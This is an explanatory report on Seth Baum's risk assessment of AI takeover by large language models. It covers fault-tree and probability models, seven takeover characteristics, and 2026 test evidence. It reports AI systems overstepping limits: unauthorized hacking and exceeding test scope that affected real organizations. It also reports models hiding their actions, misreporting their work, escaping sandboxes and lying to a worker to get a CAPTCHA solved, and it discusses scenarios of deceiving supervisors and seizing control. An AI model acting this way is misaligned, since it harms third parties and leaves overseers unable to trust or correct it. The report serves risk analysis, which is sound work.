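# Seth Baum's Assessment of Takeover Catastrophe Risk from Large Language Models

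## The question Baum asked and GCRI's earlier superintelligence models

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum analyzes whether large language models could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. Baum is co-founder and executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies extreme threats to humanity. The article appeared online in the journal *Risk Analysis* in mid-2024 and, according to Baum's *Publications* list, in the April 2025 issue (volume 45, number 4, pages 752–765). Baum concludes that the models of 2023 and early 2024 fell well short of what a takeover may require, but that later models might pose some risk. Newer systems have since replaced the ones Baum examined, so the conclusion about "current" models applies to that period.

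A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and uses them to produce text, usually in reply to a user. Given what the user has typed, the model picks the token (a short string of text) that best fits the patterns it has learned, adds it, and repeats. Baum's main examples are ChatGPT and GPT-4, both from OpenAI.

Baum defines a takeover catastrophe as one or more AI systems taking control of the world and using that control in a way that causes catastrophe. Control means that the future depends mainly on what the AI systems do and that people can no longer shut them down. The systems might gain control by hacking critical infrastructure, manipulating people over the internet or using robots, and Baum also allows for methods that nobody has yet imagined. Catastrophe means a large loss of moral value, such as human extinction,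 a steep fall in population or suffering on a great scale. Nobody has to intend the catastrophe for it to happen. In one of Baum's examples, AI systems with the goal of maximizing economic production automate the entire economy and leave most people to starve.

Most of the article concerns whether LLMs could take control of the world. Baum reasons that how they would use that power matters only if they can get it, and that even a harmless takeover would be a momentous event.

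### Two takeover scenarios

Earlier writers on AI takeover had concentrated on two kinds of scenario. In rapid takeover, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system gains enormous capabilities in a short time, perhaps by improving its own source code or seizing more computing power. It thwarts attempts to shut it down, suppresses rival systems and pursues its objective, with catastrophic results if that objective conflicts with human interests. In Baum's language-model version, an advanced LLM has the task of picking the best token. It could do this better with more resources, so it takes over the world and converts everything into a giant factory for identifying tokens, killing humanity as a side effect.

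Gradual takeover, which Baum draws from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, involves many connected AI systems. At first the systems bring people real benefits, so people entrust them with more and more of the economy, until the systems can run without human help. In the language-model version, firms use LLMs to automate one job after another, including managing the computers that control industrial, military and infrastructure systems. This brings profits and growth, but eventually people cannot remove the automation without serious breakdowns. Human oversight then lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people lose the resources they need to survive.

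Baum presents both stories as illustrations, not predictions, and acknowledges that they may seem fanciful. The token factory requires a single system that can overcome all human opposition. The AI in the automated economy can be much less capable, as long as it is useful enough that people keep giving it work. Firms were already exploring that kind of automation when Baum wrote.

### ASI-PATH

GCRI researchers had been modeling AI takeover since before LLMs became prominent. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum 2016, published in a journal in 2017) introduced a model called ASI-PATH. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities and uses the gains to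 improve them further.

Barrett and Baum's scenario has five steps. First, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself. The seed AI then starts a "takeoff" of successively more intelligent AIs. The takeoff produces one or more superintelligences. These gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. Finally, they use that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. The last two steps are separate because Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that the loss of human control is not in itself a catastrophe. Baum's 2024 definition keeps the same division.

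To analyze the story they used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into the events and conditions that must combine to produce it. Engineers use fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants, among other things. The failure stands at the top, and each layer shows what could bring about the layer above it. Logic gates connect the layers: below an AND gate every event has to occur, while below an OR gate any one of them is enough. In ASI-PATH, AND gates join six conditions:

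1. Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Conditions 1 to 3 give the AI the power to cause a catastrophe, and conditions 4 to 6 lead it to use that power. All six must hold, so blocking any one prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum therefore attached possible interventions to the lower branches of the tree. For instance, review boards could steer funding away from dangerous projects, making condition 2 less likely.

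They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure of some of the logic, and labeled two gates "AND/OR?" in the branch on specific measures for safe goals because they did not know how the failures of different measures would combine.

### The 2017 calculation

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers into the tree. They took them from a published disagreement between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticized central arguments of *Superintelligence*. Because the gates are all AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the six conditions:

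P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

This strictly holds only if the conditions are independent or if each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met. Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 because the disagreement did not concern them. For each of the other three, they estimated one value from Bostrom's position and another from Goertzel's, then weighted the two by how plausible they found each position.

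The containment question (P3) was whether people would notice in time that an AI had bad values. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates, realizes that its values differ from those of its makers, and hides the difference until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel thought a less-than-human AI couldn't keep up such a deception, because a web of lies soon becomes very complicated. Baum and colleagues used the name "sordid stumble" for the view that an AI with bad values would reveal them before it became able to hide them, and they gave this view a weight of 0.9. They noted that AI systems of the time could learn to recognize faces but were nowhere near outwitting humans with lies. They also expected the bad behavior to appear early enough to leave plenty of time for containment.

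The dispute over P4 concerned how hard it is to give an AI values that humans would want. Bostrom argued that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are easier to build into an AI than anything resembling human values. Goertzel drew on a milder thesis, that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but not extraordinarily so. Baum and colleagues favored the milder thesis, giving it a weight of 0.7.

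Baum and colleagues sided with Bostrom on P5, the chance that an AI would fail to make its own goals safe. Bostrom argued that an AI has a reason to keep its present goals because its future self is then more likely to achieve them. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values. Baum and colleagues saw no reason to expect this convergence and gave Bostrom's position 0.9.

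| Condition | Value from Bostrom's position | Value from Goertzel's position | Weights (Bostrom, Goertzel) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails (P3) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make goals safe (P4) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.55 |
| AI fails to make its own goals safe (P5) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.905 |

The product is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Bostrom's arguments alone give 0.51 and Goertzel's alone give 0.10. Equal weights on each condition give 0.26.

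The heavy weight on the sordid stumble barely changes these figures. If the treacherous turn received 0.9 instead, the total would rise only to about 0.29, because Baum and colleagues let this dispute change P3 by just 0.1. Containment also depends on the speed of the takeoff and on barriers around the finished superintelligence. The weight mainly reflects the kind of danger they expected, a clumsy AI that gives itself away. In 2024 Baum was more guarded, and listed the possibility that LLMs are concealing their abilities among the reasons not to put their chance of takeover at zero.

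The method of combining the experts' estimates matters about as much. Averaging them condition by condition treats whether Bostrom is right on one question as unrelated to whether he is right on the next. Averaging the two experts' final answers instead, again with equal weights, would give about 0.31.

Baum and colleagues did not want readers to rely on any of these numbers, because they had made the estimates "with little effort, largely for illustration and discussion purposes" and thought some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They had no justification for setting three conditions to 1, and believed that P2, the probability that a seed AI is created, was far below 1. A P2 of 0.1 would cut the total from 0.25 to 0.025. For these reasons they called 0.25 a likely overestimate. They also warned that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, in which case the probability might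 be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The exercise did offer a way to find the source of a disagreement. Baum and colleagues showed this with confinement, the practice of cutting an AI off from the outside world. Strong confinement should lower P3, because the AI has fewer ways to gain power, but it may raise P4, because an AI with little human contact has less chance to learn human values. Bostrom had favored physically isolating the scientists on a superintelligence project, while Goertzel had argued that openness would be safer. In the model, they were emphasizing different conditions. Which of them was right depends on how strongly confinement affects each condition, and Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate that.

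### Why 2023 called for a new analysis

All of this work concerned hypothetical machines. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led people to fear takeover by existing systems or their immediate successors. In a summary of Baum's article, GCRI called this "a historic change" in both the risk and its analysis, because researchers could now compare theories of takeover with the behavior of real systems.

The fear became a public matter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories, who numbered more than 27,000 by early May, asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and also raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs. A week later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in TIME that humanity would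 not get a second try at controlling such a technology, and called for a global moratorium.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring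 active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The two sides' concerns about present and future risks overlapped. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence. Her work had dealt with how existing AI affects decisions about nuclear war and climate change. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously.

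Baum accepted that present harms such as low-paid labor, misinformation, environmental damage and biased text were important, but replied that this "does not necessitate zero attention to takeover risk". How much attention the risk should get depends on its size, which a risk analysis can help to establish. Finding a low risk would give a firmer basis for turning to other problems, while finding a high risk would call for action. Baum added that a catastrophe this severe can merit study even when experts agree that it is very unlikely, because they may be mistaken. Baum found it plausible that AI companies encourage fear of takeover to make their products look powerful, but thought this was at odds with companies' usual habit of playing risks down.

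This answers the claim that takeover deserves no attention at all. It does not settle whether talk of takeover draws attention away from other concerns, and later evidence on that is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to existential-risk narratives became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. That is evidence against distraction in individuals, but funding and regulatory agendas may work differently, and the study did not resolve that question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) casts doubt on the related claim that existential-risk talk drives hype and investment, because the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

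One also cannot simply defer to experts on where attention should go, because their concerns differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8 percent, and dangerous capabilities drew 21.6 percent.

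For the new analysis, Baum listed seven characteristics that AI systems may need for a takeover catastrophe, related them in a short equation, and compared them with what LLMs had actually done, rather than simply updating ASI-PATH. That model treats recursive self-improvement as the way to superintelligence, so it does not cover a gradual takeover by many ordinary systems. In the new analysis, self-improvement is part of one of the seven characteristics, and the definition of the problem no longer includes superintelligence.

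## The risk equation, the seven characteristics and the question of goals

Six of Baum's seven characteristics (C1 to C6) are capabilities, such as planning and hacking, and the last (C7) is the pursuit of dangerous goals. The capabilities come from *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom describes them as those a single AI would need for a rapid takeover. Baum added C7 to cover whether systems that could take over would do so and cause a catastrophe.

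Baum also compared the list with four later works. In a 2021 essay on gradual takeover, Critch emphasized planning and natural language, which AI systems could use to develop other, economically productive systems. In a 2022 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named planning, strategic awareness and some mix of skills in fields such as science, business, politics, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith's 2023 report on "scheming" AIs and a 2023 paper by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues dealt with systems that deceive their supervisors to escape human control. The table shows how Baum matched these works to the list.

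| Characteristic | Meaning | Works besides Bostrom's that include it |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Intelligence amplification | The systems increase their own cognitive abilities, for instance by gaining computing power, copying themselves or changing their code | None of the four |
| C2: Strategizing | They plan toward distant goals in complex settings, against intelligent opposition | All four |
| C3: Social manipulation | They get people and institutions to help them, knowingly or not, by means such as persuasion, trade, deception or coercion | All four |
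| C4: Hacking | They find and exploit security flaws despite human opposition | Carlsmith (2022) |
| C5: Technology research | They lead the creation of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that help them overcome people | Carlsmith (2022) |
| C6: Economic productivity | They earn money to buy resources, or automate the economy until it no longer needs people | Critch; Carlsmith (2022) |
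| C7: Dangerous goals | They pursue goals that would lead them to take over and cause a catastrophe, on purpose or as a side effect | Carlsmith (2023); Ngo and colleagues |

Baum infers that strategizing and social manipulation may be especially important, and finds it hard to imagine a takeover without a good deal of strategizing. Intelligence amplification may matter most in a rapid takeover, because it could give one system a massive advantage over everyone else.

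The comparison suggests that the list omits nothing obvious, but it can't show that any item on it is necessary. Baum warns that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. For example, people might hand over the economy to AI systems that are poor at hacking, and a system with all seven characteristics might still fail to take over.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with advanced abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Baum leaves the terms AGI and superintelligence out of the list because they are milestones in cognitive ability, whereas the article is about takeover. A group of AI systems that runs the economy might take control without reaching either milestone.

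Baum also leaves out some detail on purpose, since a precise account of what takeover requires could help a malicious or reckless person build a dangerous system. As a result, Baum doesn't specify what level of hacking or planning skill would be enough for takeover, so readers have to judge how far existing models fall short of it.

### The equation

Baum relates the characteristics in what the article calls a highly simplified model:

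R = PT(C1, ..., C6) × PK(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe, expressed here as a probability. PT is the probability that the AI systems are able to take over, which depends on their capabilities. PK is the probability of a takeover catastrophe given that they are able to take over, which depends on their goals. A sentence after the equation gives PT as a function of C7, but this is apparently a slip for PK, since the equation pairs C7 with PK.

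R is the risk from particular AI systems, not from all AI. An analyst could estimate it for GPT-4 alone or for a network of models that manages part of an economy. Adding up the estimates for individual models would not give the total risk from AI, because in a gradual takeover the danger comes from many systems working together.

Baum does not specify how the six capabilities combine to determine PT. Multiplying six probabilities, as Baum and colleagues did with the conditions of ASI-PATH, would treat each capability as a separate requirement, but the capabilities can support or replace one another. A system that is weak at hacking might trick an employee into revealing a password, and one that earns money could spend it on research. PT may also depend on capabilities that nobody has listed. Baum calls the model "lightly structured" because the theory of takeover is too uncertain for a full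 calculation.

Some invented numbers show how the equation behaves. Suppose that PK is 0.5, so that systems able to take over would cause a catastrophe half the time:

| PT (invented) | PK (invented) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05, or 1 in 20 |

A hundredfold change in PT produces a hundredfold change in R, while raising PK from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 would only double R. R can never be larger than PT, so good evidence that a system cannot take over is enough to show that the risk is low, whatever its goals are. This supports Baum's decision to concentrate on capabilities.

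Good evidence of safe goals would also lower the risk. With a PT of 0.1, a PK of 0.005 would bring R back down to 0.0005. But such evidence is harder to obtain, because researchers mostly study how LLMs respond to users, which Baum notes gives limited insight into the models' internal goals.

### What changed from ASI-PATH

Self-improvement is now one part of C1 and no longer a requirement, so the equation can cover both gradual and rapid takeover. Its terms are also easier to compare with real systems, because researchers can test whether GPT-4 can plan or write malicious code, whereas in 2016 nobody could observe how a superintelligence would respond to containment.

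The drawback is that the equation has no separate term for what people do to prevent a takeover. Barrett and Baum had made the failure of containment one of their six conditions and had shown ways to prevent it, such as building restrictions into an AI, using other AIs to hold it back, or enhancing human abilities so that people could keep up. In the equation, all of this has to be included in PT, which Baum describes as a function of the AI's capabilities. The definitions do allow for resistance, since C4 means hacking "despite human opposition". But a model would presumably be less likely to take over from an isolated computer than with open internet access, and the equation does not show this difference.

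Deterrence also no longer has a separate term. Deterring an AI means convincing it that causing a catastrophe would be against its interests, and this would now have to count toward PK. Losing this term matters less, because Bostrom had argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, and the 2017 calculation had set the term to 1.

Because PK is a single value, it also doesn't show why an AI's goals might be unsafe. Barrett and Baum had distinguished several kinds of human failure: developers might not try to make the goals safe, or they might rely on a mistaken theory, make a coding error, or suffer sabotage. Each failure would need a different remedy.

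Baum assigns no probabilities to the new equation, returning to the approach of 2016 after the illustrative numbers of 2017.

Some later risk assessments separate the questions that the equation combines. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its own Claude models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developers intended) is very unlikely to be both pervasive and undetected. It argues separately that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment, though it is less sure that they would work against the pervasive, undetected kind. A critic can therefore accept Anthropic's view of the models' abilities while rejecting its confidence in the safeguards.

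### Would a language model have dangerous goals?

Baum divides C7 into two questions: whether LLMs would take over the world if they could, and whether they would then cause a catastrophe.

The argument that LLMs would have dangerous goals, which also underlies the token factory, is that an LLM whose goal is to pick the best token has a reason to seize more computing power and no need for humans. Similar reasoning applies to many simple goals. Barrett and Baum had cited AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's example of an AI with the goal of playing chess well that hoards the world's resources to play better. Baum adds that theoretical research had found AI systems resembling LLMs likely to have dangerous goals unless people carefully designed them not to.

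The counterargument is that LLMs may not understand the world. They find statistical patterns in text, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that understanding requires more than this. Without understanding, an LLM might have no notion of escaping its limitations or acquiring resources, in which case it would not have dangerous goals even if it were able to take over.

Baum finds limited reassurance in models that seem safe because they have no awareness of the outside world. Such models probably could not take over anyway, and a model that did have this awareness might well have dangerous goals.

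Because ability and goals are connected in this way, PK should describe only models that could take over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a future model has a 50 percent chance of understanding the world. If it does, PT is 0.1 and PK is 0.5. If it doesn't, it cannot take over and has no dangerous goals, so both are 0. The risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025. Averaging PT and PK separately over the two cases gives 0.05 and 0.25. Multiplying these gives 0.0125, half the correct figure, because the average for PK includes the case in which the model could not take over.

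Baum's reply is more convincing for a rapid takeover, in which an AI has to outwit people trying to stop it. In a gradual takeover, people hand over control themselves, so the models don't need a concept of seizing it. The models could still cause a catastrophe by pursuing the production goals firms gave them, and a poor understanding of the world might make their behavior more harmful.

The article treats dangerous goals (C7) as an open question. Its overall finding about takeover capability covers only C1 to C6, as does Baum's summary for GCRI. However, Baum (2026) wrote on a personal website in July 2026 that the article found LLMs "fell short across all seven". The article does not support this claim for C7.

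### Is the goal really to pick the best token?

The token-factory argument has a weak premise. Baum defines an LLM's goal as identifying the token that best matches its training parameters, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. But a model already calculates how well each token matches whenever it runs, so taking over the world would not improve the result. Extra resources would help only with a broader goal, such as predicting text as accurately as possible by any means. Training a model to predict text also does not necessarily give it a desire to predict text better. In a related footnote, Baum acknowledges that some researchers describe LLMs as having "objectives" rather than goals.

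Predicting tokens is also only the first stage of training. In later stages, known as post-training, developers may reward answers that people prefer or code that passes automatic checks. OpenAI had already used human preferences to train ChatGPT, and Baum's introduction mentions the low-wage workers who helped steer LLMs away from harmful text. Post-training has since become more important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

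A model trained in this way may act more as if its goal is to complete the user's task. But researchers cannot infer its goal from its training alone, because different goals can lead to the same rewarded behavior. A model might complete tasks because it aims to be helpful, or because it aims to look helpful until it has more freedom. The second possibility is the kind of deception that concerned Carlsmith and Ngo.

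The change makes a token factory less plausible, but a goal of completing tasks carries a similar danger because more resources and fewer restrictions can also help with a difficult task. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reported that the model was generally reliable, but that its rare and most concerning failures tended to involve "reckless" measures to complete a difficult task for a user. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide what they had done.

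### Tests and incidents in 2026

More serious incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Because the models had false information about their situation, these cases are weak evidence that they were willing to harm real targets.

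In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In those runs, the model failed to stay within limits while pursuing an assigned task. C7 requires much more, namely goals that would lead to control of the world and a catastrophe.

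Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was better at finding software vulnerabilities. In controlled tests, it was also less prone to escape from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program separate from other systems. A more capable model can therefore be less prone to escape, and in Baum's equation PT could rise while PK falls. Some of the improvement may reflect models' growing ability to recognize tests, so it may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

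In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests showed the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

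For C7, the inaccurate accounts are more troubling than the overreach, because a model that misreports its actions is harder to check for dangerous goals. OpenAI's testers caught the behavior before release, much as the "sordid stumble" view would predict. But testers can count only the deception they notice, so catching this case is little evidence of how often a more skillful model would escape detection.

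## The six takeover capabilities in 2024 and now

Baum took his evidence from research papers, news reports and other published work, some of it not peer-reviewed, and ran no tests for the article. Developers had not always disclosed how they built their models, and even they did not fully understand how the models worked internally. The comparison therefore depends on whatever other researchers had tested by early 2024.

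Researchers have since tested models much more, so readers can check each gap Baum described against results from 2026. Most of these results show what a model can do when a person asks it to. In a rapid takeover, a model would have to use its skills for its own ends and against people's wishes, which is much harder to test.

### Intelligence amplification (C1)

By 2022, researchers had already used language models' own output to improve them in limited ways. Huang and colleagues had a model write answers to existing questions, including word problems in math and science, and then trained it on those answers, which made it better at questions of the same type. Haluptzok and colleagues had models write a million new programming problems with solutions, which they used to improve the models' coding. They took inspiration from AlphaZero, an AI system that became superhuman at chess, shogi and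 Go by playing against itself.

Baum accepted these studies as proof of principle but still saw a large gap. Each method worked in a narrow domain, while takeover may require ability in many. Progress at the frontier came from companies' huge investments in computing power, hardware and software. Baum wrote that it would be "a much bigger concern" if existing LLMs were doing most of the cutting-edge research and development.

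According to Anthropic figures in Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the level of automation. The 26 percent figure therefore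 depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic's pace would have been only about 1.2 times what it was before.

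The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

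People still direct the research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic described agents that build and train models themselves as a future development, but gave no date.

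Baum's condition is therefore unmet if it means that AI leads most of the work. But the share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so AI could meet it soon unless the remaining tasks prove much harder to automate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

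### Strategizing (C2)

In Baum's view, planning was the models' most prominent weakness. In one simple test, Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". This is difficult for a system that writes one token at a time, because it has to take the last word into account when choosing the first. Even after the researchers suggested using a noun, a verb and another noun, GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Other planning tests produced similar failures.

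Some models produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, behaviors theorists had long expected of an AI seeking power. Baum cautioned that this did not show the models had such aims, because they might only have been imitating patterns in their training text.

By 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and carry out many steps) could complete long tasks, but their performance remained uneven. OpenAI reported that its AI research intern could handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

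METR measures this kind of ability as a "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The headline figure is usually the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. METR also gives the length for an 80 percent chance, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as always much shorter and more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent without reviewing its work.

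Reliability matters for takeover because a long plan can fail at many points. Suppose an agent must complete ten tasks for its plan to work and gets one attempt at each. If every task has an 80 percent chance of success, the plan works about 11 percent of the time. At 50 percent per task, it works about 0.1 percent of the time. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better.

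The basic planning failures of 2023 are thus a poor guide to current models. But C2 also includes planning against intelligent opponents, which time horizons do not measure. According to Metavert, METR's tasks concentrate on software engineering because success is clear and agents can check their own work. People resisting a takeover would adapt to the AI, which might not learn that a step had failed until it was too late.

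### Social manipulation (C3)

Language was the models' strength, and Baum already saw substantial promise here in 2024. In an incident that OpenAI reported, an LLM asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether the request came from a robot, the model replied that it was a human with a vision impairment.

That was a single anecdote, but other researchers had studied deception more systematically. O'Gara designed a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. LLMs could succeed at it, and more advanced models did better. Baum noted that a game is much simpler than real social life. Models also tended to make up facts or write sensible-sounding text that missed the point. For example, Goertzel asked ChatGPT for managerial advice on creating a new universe and got advice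 better suited to running a small business.

Possible deception has since turned up outside games. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to hide some of their actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra could give an inaccurate account of its work, although an inaccurate account can also be a mistake. These cases are relevant to C3 because an AI attempting a takeover might have to deceive the people who supervise it.

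The cases also don't show whether a model could recruit people to help it escape control. To do that, it would have to win over someone with reasons to refuse, such as an engineer who has security training and colleagues to consult.

### Hacking (C4)

In the studies Baum reviewed, people used LLMs as tools for tasks such as repairing hardware bugs, looking for weaknesses in computer systems and writing code to steal login details. For takeover, Baum was concerned about AI systems that hack autonomously to pursue their own goals, for instance to escape restrictions or seize computing power. The models seemed to need further abilities before they could carry out cyber operations on their own, especially at the level a takeover might require.

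LLMs' technical skill has since grown a great deal. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had improved sharply, and gave it to selected organizations to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

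Models can also carry out operations without a person directing each step, as Claude models did in the UK AI Security Institute's test and in the four incidents that Anthropic examined. Such models are no longer only tools that help a human hacker.

Still, people had assigned the tasks in all these cases. A model that breaks rules to finish an assignment is acting autonomously in the sense that nobody chose or approved the particular action, but it may have no purpose beyond the assignment. To take over, a model would have to keep hacking toward a goal that its users had not given it, while people tried to stop it.

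METR researchers studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they judged it plausible that agents at these companies had the means and a motive for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without people knowing. Such a deployment is far from control of the world, but METR's judgment concerns what agents might do against their developers' wishes, which an ordinary hacking test does not measure.

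Companies run agents on a scale that makes close human supervision difficult. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni. The company screens every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 20,000 actions. The total does not show how many were ordinary mistakes and how many were attempts to get around a restriction.

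### Technology research (C5)

The distinction between a tool and an autonomous system also shaped Baum's view of research. Scientists had applied LLMs to chemistry and biochemistry, where molecular structures resemble language in some ways. Some systems supplied dangerous information on making narcotics and chemical weapons. The results could also be unreliable. Meta took its scientific model Galactica offline after three days because it produced false science.

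Baum saw two obstacles to takeover. The models assisted human researchers, but an AI seeking power would have to lead the development of new technology itself. The most capable research models were also custom-built for science, so they would be worse at the other things takeover requires.

AI research is a kind of technology research, and general-purpose models have become much more useful for it. Claude, which can also write, plan and hack, leads about a quarter of this work at Anthropic. A model no longer has to be built specifically for science to make a serious contribution, at least in this field.

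But people still set the priorities, whereas an AI seeking power would have to set its own. AI research also suits models because most of it takes place on computers, while a new weapon or surveillance system would need materials, equipment and physical testing. And helping a company build better models is different from developing technology to gain power over people.

### Economic productivity (C6)

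Baum expected LLMs to bring significant productivity gains. Some studies had found that they helped lower-skilled workers most, whereas earlier computer technology often automated low-skill tasks. But hallucinations and poor planning seemed to make the models unsuitable for running an entire economy, and many jobs involve more than language. The LLM business was also financially shaky, and Baum cited a report that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022.

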